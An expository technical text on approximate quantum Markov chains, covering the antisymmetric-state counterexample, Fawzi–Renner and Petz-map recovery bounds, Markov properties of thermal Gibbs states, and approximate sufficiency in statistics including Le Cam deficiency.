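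In the second example, A and C each have dimension d, and their joint state is uniform over all vectors unchanged by swapping A and C. A third system, B, makes the whole state pure. The conditional information is then 1 − log₂(1 + 1/d), which is less than 1 bit, while the distance is at least log₂ d, or about 10 bits for d = 1,000. Any upper bound on the distance must therefore grow with the dimension. But in this family the conditional information approaches 1 bit, not zero, as d grows.

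### The antisymmetric state

A failure with vanishing conditional information comes from the antisymmetric state α_d on A and C, which again have dimension d. This state is the uniform mixture of all vectors that change sign when A and C are swapped. For two qubits, the only such vector is (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2. According to *Asymptotic quantification of entanglement with a single copy* (2024), physicists jokingly call α_d the "universal counterexample in entanglement theory".

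The conditional information depends on the choice of B. Christandl, Schuch and Winter (2009), in *Entanglement of the Antisymmetric State*, take k systems of dimension d in the uniform mixture over all vectors that change sign when any two of the systems trade places. These vectors form a space of dimension (d choose k), because each basis vector corresponds to a choice of k different values out of d. If one discards some of the systems, the rest are in the same kind of state. Let A and C be two of the systems and B the other k − 2. Each of the four entropies is then the logarithm of a binomial coefficient, and

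I(A;C|B) = log₂ [(d choose k−1)² / ((d choose k)(d choose k−2))] = log₂ [k/(k−1) · (d−k+2)/(d−k+1)].

For even d, this is smallest at k = d/2 + 1, where it equals 2 log₂(1 + 2/d), or about 5.8/d bits.

Sutter's shorter argument gives a slightly weaker rate but shows why the conditional information must become small as d grows. The mutual information between the first of the d systems and all the others is at most 2 log₂ d bits. By the chain rule, it is the sum of d − 1 terms, each the mutual information between the first system and a later one, conditioned on any systems between them. At least one term is therefore no larger than 2 log₂ d/(d − 1).

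The distance to the nearest exact chain, however, does not shrink. A yes/no measurement can test whether a pair is antisymmetric. The state α_d always passes. Two independent systems in pure states |a⟩ and |c⟩ pass with probability (1 − |⟨a|c⟩|²)/2, which is at most ½, and the same bound holds for any mixture of such pairs. Every separable state is therefore at a trace distance of at least ½ from α_d. In an exact chain, A and C are in a separable state, and discarding B cannot increase the trace distance, so every exact chain is at least ½ away from the full state of A, B and C. The same test shows that the relative entropy to any exact chain is at least 1 bit.

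By Pinsker's inequality, a classical distribution with the same conditional information would be within √(2/d) of an exact chain:

| d | I(A;C|B) in bits | Largest distance for a classical distribution | Smallest distance for the quantum state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.00058 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000058 | 0.0014 | 0.5 |

The test also shows that measuring B cannot produce a classical variable that keeps the conditional information as small as B does. After any measurement on B, whatever the result, A and C are still antisymmetric and pass the test with certainty. Independent systems would fail it at least half the time, so A and C share at least 1 bit of information given the result. For d = 100, the conditional information is 0.057 bit before B is measured and at least 1 bit afterward.

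No other choice of B could make the conditional information vanish much faster. For any B, half of I(A;C|B) is an upper bound on the number of secret bits per copy that the holders of A and C can extract from many copies of their state. Christandl, Schuch and Winter (2011), in *Highly Entangled States With Almost No Secrecy*, cite a known extraction rate of at least 1/d for α_d, so I(A;C|B) is at least 2/d for every B. They also show that creating α_d requires at least 0.415 maximally entangled pair of qubits per copy, however large d is. The discrepancy also persists over many copies, because the relative entropy to the nearest separable state grows by at least 0.207 bit with each copy.

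### Where the dimension enters

If the dimensions are fixed, the compactness argument applies to quantum states as it does to distributions on finite alphabets. Salzmann and colleagues bound the trace distance to the nearest exact chain by a function of the conditional information and the total dimension. For each dimension, this function goes to zero with the conditional information. Their proof uses Omar Fawzi and Renato Renner's result that C can be approximately recovered from B when the conditional information is small. Discarding C and rebuilding it then almost reproduces the original state. By compactness, there is a nearby state that the same kind of process reproduces exactly, and this state is an exact chain.

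Nobody has found an explicit form of this function. Salzmann and colleagues study a related problem, in which an operation acts on only one of two systems and nearly preserves their joint state. They show that no bound of the form c·dᵇ·εᵃ holds, where ε is the error and a, b and c are positive constants.

In the antisymmetric example, B is by far the largest system. For d = 100, A and C would each fit into 7 qubits, but B consists of 49 systems whose joint state occupies about 10²⁹ dimensions, enough to need 97 qubits. Reducing the conditional information to 0.01 bit requires d to be about 580 and B to have more than 570 qubits. The conditional information multiplied by the number of qubits in B stays close to 5.8 as d grows, so this family alone does not rule out a bound in terms of that product.

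A bound on how far A and C are from being unentangled need not depend on the dimension of B. A theorem in *Faithful Squashed Entanglement* (Brandão, Christandl and Yard, 2010) implies that the trace distance between the joint state of A and C and the nearest separable state is at most about 14.6·√(d_A·d_C·I(A;C|B)), where d_A and d_C are the dimensions of A and C. For the antisymmetric state, which is far from separable, this bound exceeds 1 and is therefore trivial.

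The theorem itself contains no dimension at all, because it restricts the measurements. Suppose the holders of A and C are in separate laboratories. The first measures A and reports the result to the second, who then measures C. There is always a separable state that they can tell apart from the true one with a probability of at most

½ + 0.59·√I(A;C|B),

where ½ is pure guessing. For the antisymmetric state with d = 1,000,000, this is 50.14%. Someone who brings A and C together and applies the antisymmetry test can identify the state correctly at least 75% of the time. Rubboli, Argand and Wilde (2026), in *Log-Euclidean Rényi Conditional Mutual Information*, extend this kind of lower bound to a whole family of quantities that generalise conditional information, along with the upper bound by the distance to exact chains.

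## Recovering what was lost: the Fawzi-Renner bound

Exact quantum Markov chains are useful because someone who holds B can restore a lost C. Fawzi and Renner proved in *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains* that this remains approximately true for approximate chains, even those far from every exact one. Their bound does not depend on dimension, whereas any bound on the distance to the nearest exact chain must.

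### From conditional information to recovery

A recovery map R is any physical operation that takes B as its input and outputs B together with a new C. Applied to the state ρ_AB that remains after the loss, it produces a restored state R(ρ_AB) of all three systems. The theorem is that for every state ρ_ABC there is a recovery map with

I(A;C|B) ≥ −2 log₂ F(ρ_ABC, R(ρ_AB)).

Here F is the fidelity, a measure of how similar two states are. For probability distributions P and Q, it is the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all x, which is 1 if P and Q are equal and 0 if no value can occur under both. For quantum states ρ and σ, it is the smallest value of this sum over all measurements, where P and Q are the distributions of outcomes from measuring ρ and σ. This equals the sum of the singular values of √ρ√σ. Many papers call the square of this number the fidelity, which removes the factor 2 from the theorem.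 The trace distance between two states is at most √(1 − F²).

If I(A;C|B) is 0.01 bit, the theorem guarantees a fidelity of at least 2^(−0.005), or about 0.9965. The trace distance is then at most 0.083, so the probability of any measurement outcome differs by at most 8.3 percentage points between the true and restored states. For random variables, recovering C by drawing it from P(c|b) gives a KL error of exactly I(A;C|B), and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the distance by 0.059. The quantum guarantee is therefore weaker by a factor of only about √2.

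Fidelity never exceeds 1, so the theorem also implies that the conditional mutual information I(A;C|B) is never negative, which is strong subadditivity. If I(A;C|B) is zero, the fidelity must be 1, which gives Petz's theorem on exact recovery.

### The Petz map

The classical recovery map multiplies P(a,b) by P(b,c) and divides by P(b). With matrices, the order of multiplication matters. Petz's version does half of each operation from either side:

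X ↦ ρ_BC^½ (ρ_B^(−½) X ρ_B^(−½) ⊗ 1_C) ρ_BC^½,

where 1_C is the identity matrix on C. This arrangement keeps all eigenvalues non-negative and the trace equal to 1. If all the matrices are diagonal, the map draws C from P(c|b).

The Petz map restores every exact chain perfectly. Several physicists conjectured that it also works well for approximate chains, first in terms of trace distance and then in a sharper form that uses fidelity, as Li and Winter (2014) recount in *Squashed entanglement, k-extendibility, quantum Markov chains, and recovery maps*. These conjectures were still open when Li and Winter revised the paper in 2017. Fawzi and Renner proved the bound for a variant that applies one unitary (a reversible change of the quantum state) to B before the Petz map and another to B and C after it.

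For the antisymmetric state, the plain Petz map satisfies the bound, and we can compute its error exactly. The map appends one more system of dimension d in a random state and projects onto the states that change sign when any two systems are swapped. The restored state of A, B and C passes a test for complete antisymmetry with probability exactly 2^(−I(A;C|B)). Its fidelity with the true state is the square root of this probability, so the theorem's inequality holds with equality. For d = 10,000, the restored state is at a trace distance of 0.0004 from the true one, while every exact chain is at a distance of at least 0.5.

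The restored state is therefore not an exact chain either. Sutter and Renner, in *Necessary criterion for approximate recoverability*, explain why this requires the map to disturb B. If a recovery map leaves the joint state of A and B unchanged, then H(A|BC) in the output is at least the original H(A|B), because processing B cannot reduce the uncertainty about A. It is also at most H(A|B) in the output, which is unchanged. The two are therefore equal, so the output has no conditional information and is an exact chain. A classical map can read B without changing it. For the antisymmetric state, a good map must change the joint state of A and B slightly, which is enough to leave the restored state almost half the maximum distance from every exact chain.

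### A proof with many copies

Fawzi and Renner consider n copies of the state. Just as a long run of coin tosses almost certainly has about the expected share of heads, n copies of ρ_B have nearly all their weight on eigenvalues close to 2^(−nH(B)). The number of distinct eigenvalues grows only like a power of n, because each is a product of n eigenvalues of ρ_B and depends only on how often each factor occurs. The fidelities in the proof, by contrast, change exponentially with n. The proof has five steps.

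1. The relative entropy between ρ_ABC and ρ_AB ⊗ 1_C is −H(C|AB). Since −2 log₂ F never exceeds the relative entropy, the fidelity for n copies is at least about 2^(nH(C|AB)/2). (It can exceed 1 here because ρ_AB ⊗ 1_C does not have trace 1.)
2. Keep only the eigenspace of the n copies of ρ_B that contributes most to the fidelity. This costs a factor that is a power of n. Within one eigenspace, ρ_B^(−½) is just a number, so one can insert it, which multiplies the bound by about 2^(nH(B)/2).
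3. Do the same for B and C together. This inserts ρ_BC^½ and multiplies the bound by about 2^(−nH(BC)/2).
4. The projections onto eigenspaces still act on all copies jointly. A lemma about states that stay the same when copies trade places replaces them with a single unitary operation on each copy, again at the cost of a power of n.
5. Take the n-th root. The powers of n tend to 1, and the remaining exponent is half of H(C|AB) + H(B) − H(BC), which is −I(A;C|B)/2.

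Steps 2 and 3 build the Petz map, and step 4 adds the unitaries. The lemma only shows that suitable unitaries exist, so the proof does not give an explicit recovery map.

### Guessing a message instead of receiving it

*Quantum Conditional Mutual Information, Reconstructed States, and State Redistribution* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2014) gives a shorter proof of a stronger bound. The proof starts from a known communication task. Bob holds B, and Alice holds C together with an extra system that makes the whole state pure. Alice wants to send C to Bob without disturbing its correlations with A, which neither of them holds. If they share enough entanglement beforehand, she can do this for n copies of the state by sending about n·I(A;C|B)/2 qubits, the fewest possible.

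Now suppose the message never arrives, and Bob replaces it with random qubits and decodes them as if they were the real message. For a message of m qubits, the true state is at most 2^(2m) times the state with the random message, in the sense that the difference has no negative eigenvalues. The relative entropy of the true state with respect to the state with the random message is therefore at most 2m bits. With m = n·I(A;C|B)/2, this bound is n·I(A;C|B) bits for n copies, or I(A;C|B) bits per copy. Bob has used only B and his own share of the entanglement, so his procedure is a recovery map.

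This map acts on all n copies jointly. To get a statement about one copy, Brandão and colleagues replace the relative entropy with the measured relative entropy, the largest KL divergence between the outcome distributions when the same measurement is made on both states. They prove that, for some recovery map, the measured relative entropy between the original and recovered states is at most I(A;C|B). This implies the fidelity bound, because −2 log₂ F never exceeds the measured relative entropy.

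The gain can be large even for classical variables. Let A and C always be equal, with the value 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise one of 2²⁰ equally likely nonzero values. B is independent of both and therefore useless for recovery. I(A;C|B) is 0.281 bit, and so is the smallest possible KL error. But the best fidelity is 0.99, for which −2 log₂ F is only 0.029 bit. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rare values, the conditional information and the KL error rise to 10.1 bits, while the fidelity stays the same because rare events barely affect it, even if the restored state makes them almost impossible.

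Brandão and colleagues left open whether the ordinary relative entropy could replace the measured one, as it does for random variables. Sutter cites quantum states that rule this out, because the relative entropy exceeds I(A;C|B) for every recovery map. However, Brandão and colleagues found that the relative entropy for the Petz map was below I(A;C|B) for about 73% of 10,000 randomly chosen pure states of three qubits.

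### An explicit map that does not depend on A

Sutter, Berta and Tomamichel (2016), in *Multivariate Trace Inequalities*, derived the stronger bound with an explicit recovery map. They started by writing I(A;C|B) as the relative entropy between ρ_ABC and exp(ln ρ_AB + ln ρ_BC − ln ρ_B), a matrix that is generally not a state. To obtain a state, they had to replace the exponential of a sum with a product of exponentials.

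For two matrices, the Golden–Thompson inequality does this:

tr exp(H₁ + H₂) ≤ tr exp(H₁) exp(H₂),

with equality if H₁ and H₂ commute. Sutter and colleagues give an intuitive proof that again uses many copies. Write the inequality for n copies of exp(H₁) and exp(H₂), and delete the off-diagonal blocks of the first that connect different eigenspaces of the second. The two matrices now commute, so equality holds. The deletion costs at most a factor equal to the number of different eigenvalues, which is a power of n and disappears when one takes the n-th root.

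The inequality holds for any number of matrices if one also multiplies by powers with imaginary exponents, such as exp(itH₂), and averages over t. Without these factors, it can fail for three matrices. The factors are unitary, so they rotate the matrices without changing their eigenvalues. The four-matrix case is enough for recovery. A standard formula expresses relative entropy as the maximum, over an auxiliary matrix ω, of an expression that subtracts the trace of an exponential. The exponent has four terms: ln ρ_AB, ln ρ_BC, −ln ρ_B and ln ω. Applying the inequality to this trace gives a lower bound, which is the corresponding formula for measured relative entropy with a restored state in place of the exponential.

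The recovery map in this proof is an average of rotated Petz maps:

X ↦ ρ_BC^((1+it)/2) (ρ_B^(−(1+it)/2) X ρ_B^(−(1−it)/2) ⊗ 1_C) ρ_BC^((1−it)/2).

The weight of each t is π/(2 cosh(πt) + 2), which puts 92% of the total between −1 and 1. At t = 0, the rotated map is the original Petz map. For random variables, the rotations cancel and the map draws C from P(c|b), so the bound holds with equality.

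The map depends only on ρ_BC. This is stronger than guaranteeing that each state has some recovery map, because that map could depend on A. Suppose B and C are parts of a quantum memory, and A is everything outside the memory that is correlated with them. An engineer who knows the state of the memory can build a universal map in advance, and it will work for every A for which the conditional information is small.

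The existence of a map for each state already implies a weaker form of universality. If several states agree on B and C, we can mix them and let A include a label that records which one is present. The label is independent of B and C, so the conditional information of the mixture is the average of the individual values, and the theorem provides one map that works well on average. Because this holds for all weights in the mixture, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that a single map achieves a fidelity of at least 1 − 0.347·I(A;C|B) for each of the states. *Universal recovery map for approximate Markov chains* (2015) established the full bound for a universal map but did not yet give the map explicitly. *Multivariate Trace Inequalities, p-Fidelity, and Universal Recovery Beyond Tracial Settings* (2020) extends the trace inequalities and universal recovery to the infinite-dimensional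 operator algebras of quantum field theory, where a trace need not exist.

### Good recovery with large conditional information

The converse fails: C may be easy to restore although I(A;C|B) is large. In the classical example where A is a random string of n bits and B and C are each either a copy of it or fresh random bits, the conditional information is at least n/4 − log₂ 6. The recovery rule, which Sutter works out in full, chooses at random among three actions:

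- with probability 1/4, it keeps B and copies it into C,
- with probability 3/8, it keeps B and fills C with random bits,
- with probability 3/8, it moves B into C and fills B with random bits.

For long strings, the KL error of this rule is about 0.31 bit. With a million bits, the conditional information is at least 249,997 bits, and drawing C from P(c|b) would have a KL error of the same size. The difference comes from the cases where C is a copy of A but B is not. This rule produces such cases by moving B into C, whereas a rule that leaves B unchanged almost never does.

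Sutter and Renner therefore add a term for the disturbance of B. For every state and every recovery map,

D(ρ_ABC || R(ρ_AB)) + Λ_max ≥ I(A;C|B).

Λ_max is the smallest max-relative entropy from ρ_AB to any state of A and B that the map leaves unchanged, ignoring C. For distributions, the max-relative entropy is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), while the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio under P. If the map leaves ρ_AB unchanged, then Λ_max is zero and the error is at least I(A;C|B).

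The proof combines three facts. First, the relative entropy from ρ_ABC to any exact chain is at least I(A;C|B). Second, if the map R leaves a state τ of A and B unchanged, then R(τ) is an exact chain, by the argument about maps that do not disturb B. Third, the relative entropy from ρ_ABC to R(τ) is at most the relative entropy from ρ_ABC to R(ρ_AB) plus the max-relative entropy from R(ρ_AB) to R(τ). Applying R cannot increase the max-relative entropy, so the last term is at most the max-relative entropy from ρ_AB to τ.

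In the example with strings, the rule overwrites B with probability 3/8. Repeating it would eventually destroy all correlation between A and B, so it leaves a state unchanged only if B is random and independent of A. This makes Λ_max about n − 1 bits, far more than the inequality requires. A single application changes the state much less, and the max-relative entropy from ρ_AB to the resulting state is only 0.68 bit. This smaller number cannot replace Λ_max as the correction, because 0.31 + 0.68 is less than n/4 − log₂ 6 for long strings. Sutter and Renner also show that the inequality fails if Λ_max uses the smaller Rényi divergence of any finite order instead of the max-relative entropy.

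If A is small, good recovery does force the conditional information to be small. A recovery with trace distance Δ implies

I(A;C|B) ≤ 2Δ log₂ d_A + (1 + Δ) h(Δ/(1 + Δ)),

where d_A is the dimension of A and h is the entropy of a biased coin. If A is a single qubit and Δ is 0.01, the conditional information is at most 0.10 bit, however large B and C are.

### Copying C again and again

Li and Winter use recovery to explain what a small squashed entanglement means. The squashed entanglement of A and C is half the infimum of I(A;C|B) over all choices of B. It is zero for separable states, because a suitable B turns them into exact Markov chains. A faithful measure must also be positive for every entangled state.

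Their proof starts with a B for which I(A;C|B) is small and applies the recovery map to B repeatedly. The first application produces a second copy of C and returns B, so the map can be applied again to produce a third. Each application adds an error of at most t = √(0.693·I(A;C|B)) in trace distance, so the joint state of A and the i-th copy is within (i − 1)t of the original state of A and C. After k − 1 applications there are k copies, including the original. Shuffling them at random makes them interchangeable and averages the errors, so the joint state of A and any copy is within (k − 1)t/2 of the original state.

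The state of A and C is therefore close to a k-extendible state, one in which A can have the same relation to k different systems at once. If I(A;C|B) is one millionth of a bit, the state is within 0.0042 of an 11-extendible one. Entanglement limits such sharing: a qubit that is maximally entangled with one partner has no correlation with any other. A known theorem bounds the distance from a k-extendible state to the nearest separable state by a number of order d_C²/k, where d_C is the dimension of C. More copies lower this number but increase the recovery error. With the best choice of k, the trace distance to a separable state is at most

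1.55 · d_C · (squashed entanglement)^¼.

The measure is therefore faithful. If C is a qubit, the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 when the squashed entanglement is below about one millionth. The earlier bound by Brandão, Christandl and Yard has a better exponent, ½ instead of ¼, but also depends on the dimension of A.

The argument also explains why the antisymmetric state has so little squashed entanglement when d is large, because that state is (d − 1)-extendible. Li and Winter conclude that squashed entanglement measures how far a state is from the highly extendible states, which can be far from separable in high dimensions.

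### Are thermal states approximately Markov?

Matter in thermal equilibrium is the main physical source of approximate chains. Its state is the Gibbs state, e^(−βH) divided by its trace, where H is the matrix of energies and β is the inverse temperature. Suppose the particles sit on a lattice, H is a sum of terms that each involve only a few nearby particles, and a region B separates A from C. If the particles are classical, or if they are quantum and the terms of H commute, then A and C are exactly independent given a wide enough B, at every temperature. In the classical case, the Hammersley–Clifford theorem adds the converse that every Markov distribution with positive probabilities is a Gibbs distribution with local interactions.

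If the terms of H do not commute, one can only hope that I(A;C|B) becomes small as the width r of the region between A and C grows. Kato and Brandão (2016), in *Quantum Approximate Markov Chains are Thermal*, studied this for one-dimensional chains, along with the converse, that an approximate quantum Markov chain is close to the Gibbs state of a local H. For three systems, Sutter states the converse as a bound on the relative entropy between the state and the Gibbs state, which is at most three times I(A;C|B) for an H with one term on A and B and one on B and C.

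Results for higher dimensions came later. *Clustering of conditional mutual information and quantum Markov structure at arbitrary temperatures* (Kuwahara, 2024) proved a bound for all positive temperatures, and *Quantum Gibbs states are locally Markovian* (Chen and Rouzé, 2025) improved it. *Improved estimate of local Markovianity for quantum Gibbs states* (Yang, September 2026) improved it further. The AI model GPT-6 Astra Pro found the proof, and Yang checked and organised it. *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial* (Kim, Yang and Lee, November 2026) proved a much stronger bound for high temperatures.

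In the table, N is the number of particles in a region, S the size of its boundary and R the range of the interactions. K and κ are positive constants that depend on the temperature and the interactions and may differ from row to row.

| Result | Setting | Upper bound on the conditional information |
|---|---|---|
| Kato and Brandão | one dimension, any temperature | K·exp(−κ√r) |
| Kuwahara | any dimension and temperature | K·exp(K(N_A + N_C) − κr/log(2 + r)) |
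| Chen and Rouzé | any dimension and temperature | K·N_A·N_C·exp(K·min(N_A, N_C) − κr) |
| Yang | any dimension and temperature | K·exp(K·S_A − κr) |
| Kim and colleagues | any dimension, high temperature | K·min(S_A, S_C)·exp(−r/R) |

A bound's dependence on the size of the regions matters as much as its decay with distance. Let A be a cube in three dimensions with L particles along each edge, and let C be larger. In Chen and Rouzé's bound, the exponent becomes negative only when the buffer's width r is of order L³, far wider than the cube. Yang's bound reduces this width to order L², and Kim and colleagues' bound reduces it to order log L.

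The proofs differ. Chen and Rouzé construct a recovery map from a quantum process that drives a system towards thermal equilibrium through local changes. They let it act near A and average over time. Yang instead compares the Gibbs state with the one obtained by removing every interaction across the boundary of A. Discarding C lowers the relative entropy between the two states by at least I(A;C|B). The removed interactions all lie near A, so a distant C hardly helps to distinguish the states, and the decrease, and hence I(A;C|B), is small. The method extends to interactions that weaken as a power of the distance. The conditional information then falls as a power of r if the interactions weaken fast enough, and otherwise more slowly, as a power of 1/log r.

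All but the last of these bounds in higher dimensions require A, B and C to fill the whole system. If some particles are left out, even classical independence becomes approximate, because A and C can be correlated through the missing part. *Conditional Mutual Information and Information-Theoretic Phases of Decohered Gibbs States* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which local noise alters every particle of a classical Gibbs distribution, and finds that the conditional information still decays exponentially at high temperature. Kim and colleagues allow arbitrary separate regions of a quantum system. They show that a hot enough Gibbs state is a mixture of states in which all the particles are independent, and then work with the classical distribution of the labels in this mixture. For qubits that interact in pairs, their theorem requires a temperature about 100,000 times the total interaction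 strength per qubit, though they do not consider their thresholds tight.

Together with the Fawzi–Renner bound, these results mean that a lost region of a thermal state can be restored from its surroundings. At high temperature, widening the buffer by 4.6 R reduces the bound on the conditional information a hundredfold and the bound on the recovery error tenfold. Chen and Rouzé point out that local recovery is enough to prepare a Gibbs state patch by patch on a quantum computer, provided ordinary correlations also decay suitably uniformly with distance. Kim and colleagues conclude that hot Gibbs states belong to the same phase of matter as the completely random state.

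Recovery maps also allow a compact description of a one-dimensional system. Sutter notes that if each particle is nearly independent of the earlier ones given its immediate predecessor, one can store the state of the first two particles and a list of recovery maps, each of which adds one more particle. The errors add up, so for 1,000 particles and a total trace distance of 0.01, this argument requires each conditional information to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ bit. For a classical chain the limit is looser, about 3 × 10⁻⁷ bit, because the classical argument adds up the errors in bits and then takes a single square root, using Pinsker's inequality, while the quantum argument takes a square root at every step.

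Chen and Rouzé left open whether general thermal states at low temperature satisfy a bound that grows only moderately with the size of the regions, and Yang's bound still grows exponentially with the size of the boundary. Exponential decay cannot hold at every temperature for regions that do not fill the system. Kim and colleagues note that in some models with topological order, a form of long-range entanglement, the conditional information at low temperature stays above a fixed positive value however far apart A and C are.

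## Statistics that are only nearly sufficient

Fawzi and Renner's theorem concerns recovering a lost system from what remains. Statistics has an older version of this problem, in which someone discards the data and keeps a summary. A pollster who asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question usually keeps only the number of yes answers. If everyone answers independently and with the same probability of saying yes, the order of the answers contains no further information about that probability, and statisticians call the number a sufficient statistic. Real answers never meet these conditions exactly, so the pollster needs to know how well a nearly sufficient statistic can replace the full data.

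### What a summary loses

Suppose a data set X comes from one of two distributions, P or Q, and let T = t(X) be a summary of X. T is sufficient for the pair if the conditional distribution of X given T is the same under P and Q. Someone who has kept only T can then draw new data from this conditional distribution, and the new data will have the same distribution as X, whether X came from P or Q.

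The Neyman–Fisher factorization theorem, which *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) calls a powerful tool for identifying sufficient statistics, gives an equivalent condition:

P(x) = g_P(t(x)) · h(x) and Q(x) = g_Q(t(x)) · h(x),

with the same factor h in both. For example, a sequence of n coin tosses with k heads has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ in whatever order the heads fall. The head count k is therefore sufficient for any two values of the bias p, with h = 1.

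Relative entropy provides another test of sufficiency. D(P||Q) is the expected evidence against Q in a data set from P, and D(P_T||Q_T) is the part of that evidence that T retains, so it never exceeds D(P||Q). If D(P||Q) is finite, the two are equal exactly when T is sufficient.

To see why, split the likelihood ratio of a data set x with summary t into two factors:

P(x)/Q(x) = P_T(t)/Q_T(t) · P(x|t)/Q(x|t).

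Taking logarithms and averaging under P gives

D(P||Q) − D(P_T||Q_T) = D(P||R), where R(x) = P_T(t(x)) · Q(x|t(x)).

R is the distribution of data rebuilt from the true summary using Q's conditional distribution. The evidence lost therefore equals the KL error of the rebuilt data, however many data sets are possible. This means a statistic loses little evidence if and only if it allows a good reconstruction.

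Suppose two coins are fair under Q, while under P the first lands heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7. The summary is the number of heads.

| Outcome | P | Q | Rebuilt distribution R |
|---|---|---|---|
| both heads | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| heads, tails | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| tails, heads | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| both tails | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The full data contain 0.148 bit of evidence and the head count contains 0.132 bit. The difference, 0.016 bit, is D(P||R). Since Q assigns the two mixed outcomes equal probability, the reconstruction R assigns each of them 0.23, half of their total probability of 0.46.

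The earlier result that I(A;C|B) is a recovery error is a special case. Let Q have the same marginal distributions as P on A and on the pair (B,C), but with A independent of the pair. If the summary drops C, the evidence lost is I(A;B,C) − I(A;B), which equals I(A;C|B).

The identity requires T to be a function of the data. If T adds noise of its own, Li and Winter prove only that the loss is at least the KL error of the rebuilt data. Let X be a single bit that equals 1 with probability 0.9 under P and 0.5 under Q, and let T be X flipped with probability 0.1. The loss is 0.211 bits, but the error of the rebuilt bit is only 0.098 bits. The loss still equals the error for the pair (X,T), but ignoring T makes the error smaller.

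### The quantum inequality

For quantum systems, states ρ and σ replace P and Q, and a channel N, which can be any physical operation, replaces the summary. By the general form of Petz's theorem on exact recovery, if D(ρ||σ) is finite, it equals D(N(ρ)||N(σ)) exactly when some recovery map restores both states. *Sufficiency and Petz recovery for positive maps* (2026) describes this as a simple way to test for sufficiency.

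Junge, Renner and colleagues (2015), in *Universal recovery maps and approximate sufficiency of quantum relative entropy*, proved an approximate version. For all ρ, σ and N with finite D(ρ||σ),

D(ρ||σ) − D(N(ρ)||N(σ)) ≥ −2 log₂ F(ρ, R(N(ρ))),

where F is the fidelity. The recovery map R is an average of rotated Petz maps, and it depends only on σ and N. It restores σ perfectly, just as the classical reconstruction restores Q. If N discards C and σ is the identity matrix on A combined with ρ_BC, the inequality becomes the Fawzi–Renner bound with a universal map.

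The right-hand side contains a weaker measure of error than the classical identity does. The full relative entropy cannot replace this measure, even for conditional mutual information. Fawzi and Fawzi (2017), in *Efficient optimization of the quantum relative entropy*, found counterexamples by expressing the search for the best recovery map as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

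The map also loses its simple form. In the classical case, Q's conditional distribution always works. Its quantum counterpart is the plain Petz map, but *Quantum conditional relative entropy and quasi-factorization* (2026) reports that the fidelity bound for this map is false in general. The counterexample uses only one qubit and a channel that deletes off-diagonal entries. Weaker bounds for the plain map exist, and according to *Universal recoverability of quantum states in tracial von-Neumann algebras* (2025), Carlen and Vershynina proved the first in 2020.

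The larger loss is in the converse, because good recovery no longer guarantees a small loss of relative entropy independently of dimension. Junge and colleagues work this out for quantum error correction, where one encodes information in a subspace of dimension d and wants to undo the noise N. Let σ be the projection onto the subspace. If no state in it loses more than ε bits of relative entropy to σ, then recovery achieves a fidelity of at least 1 − ε/2 for all of them. Conversely, that fidelity guarantees only that the loss is at most

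√ε · log₂ d + h(√ε),

where h is the entropy of a biased coin. For ten encoded qubits and ε = 0.0001, the guaranteed fidelity is 0.99995, but the converse allows a loss of 0.18 bit, 1,800 times ε.

Part of the gap comes from a term that Junge and colleagues discard in their proof. They define a matrix-valued function on a strip of the complex plane and bound its size inside the strip by averages over the two edges. One edge gives the fidelities of the rotated Petz maps. The other can only strengthen the inequality, so they drop it. *Quantum data processing equality* (2026) keeps both edges and derives an exact formula for the loss of relative entropy. The second edge contributes a non-negative term, which measures a mismatch in how the two states' matrix rotations behave before and after the channel. The quantum case therefore also has an equality, but the recovery error accounts for only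 part of the loss.

### Simulating one experiment with another

Unlike an expected loss of evidence in bits, Lucien Le Cam's theory of experiments directly measures how much worse people's decisions will be when they use a nearly sufficient statistic. In this theory, an experiment assigns a probability distribution over outcomes to each possible state of the world θ. A medical test, for example, has one distribution of results for healthy patients and another for sick ones.

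By the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, an experiment E is at least as useful as an experiment F, whatever the possible actions, losses and prior probabilities of θ, exactly when one can turn outcomes of E into outcomes of F by adding noise that does not depend on θ. Suppose one test is wrong for 2% of patients, healthy or sick, and another for 3%. Reversing the first test's result at random with probability 1/96 reproduces the second test's error rates, so the first test is at least as good for any purpose. Similarly, a theorem that R. R. Bahadur published in 1954 shows that a statistic preserves the quality of every decision exactly when it is sufficient.

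*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) notes that the exact comparison is very demanding, because a single decision problem can refute it. Le Cam's deficiency measures how close the comparison is to holding. The deficiency of E relative to F is the total variation distance between the true outcomes of F and those simulated from E, for the worst θ and the best choice of noise. In the example, the better test's results cannot be simulated exactly from those of the less accurate test, whose deficiency is 0.01.

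van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, averages the distance over a prior for θ instead of taking the worst case, and gives a short proof of Le Cam's randomization theorem. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it states that the deficiency is at most ε exactly when, for every decision problem with that prior, the best expected cost with E is at most ε above the best with F.

One direction is simple. We can use E to simulate F, then follow the best rule for F. The simulated outcomes are within ε of the true ones on average, so the expected loss rises by at most ε.

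The other direction uses the decision problem of producing an outcome of F while an opponent chooses the loss function. By assumption, for every loss function some way of using E comes within ε of F. By the minimax theorem, a single way of using E then comes within ε for all loss functions at once. This is the required simulation, because under the worst loss function the difference in expected loss equals the average total variation distance. For finite sets of states and outcomes, van Rooyen computes the deficiency by linear programming.

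Together with the identity for relative entropy, this theorem limits how much worse decisions can get when evidence is lost. Data rebuilt from T with Q's conditional distribution have exactly the right distribution under Q, and by Pinsker's inequality their distribution is within √(0.347 · loss) of the right one under P. The deficiency of T relative to the full data is therefore at most this number. For the two coins the bound is 0.074, while the actual distance between P and R is 0.05. Anyone who decides from the head count alone can therefore keep the expected penalty within 0.05 of what the full data allow. The argument also covers a family of distributions, because the reconstruction uses only Q and works for every P for which T loses little evidence relative to Q.

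Conversely, a small deficiency does not imply a small loss in bits. As in the earlier example of the 10,000-bit strings, an event with probability 0.001 can account for 10 bits of expected evidence yet affect only one decision in a thousand.

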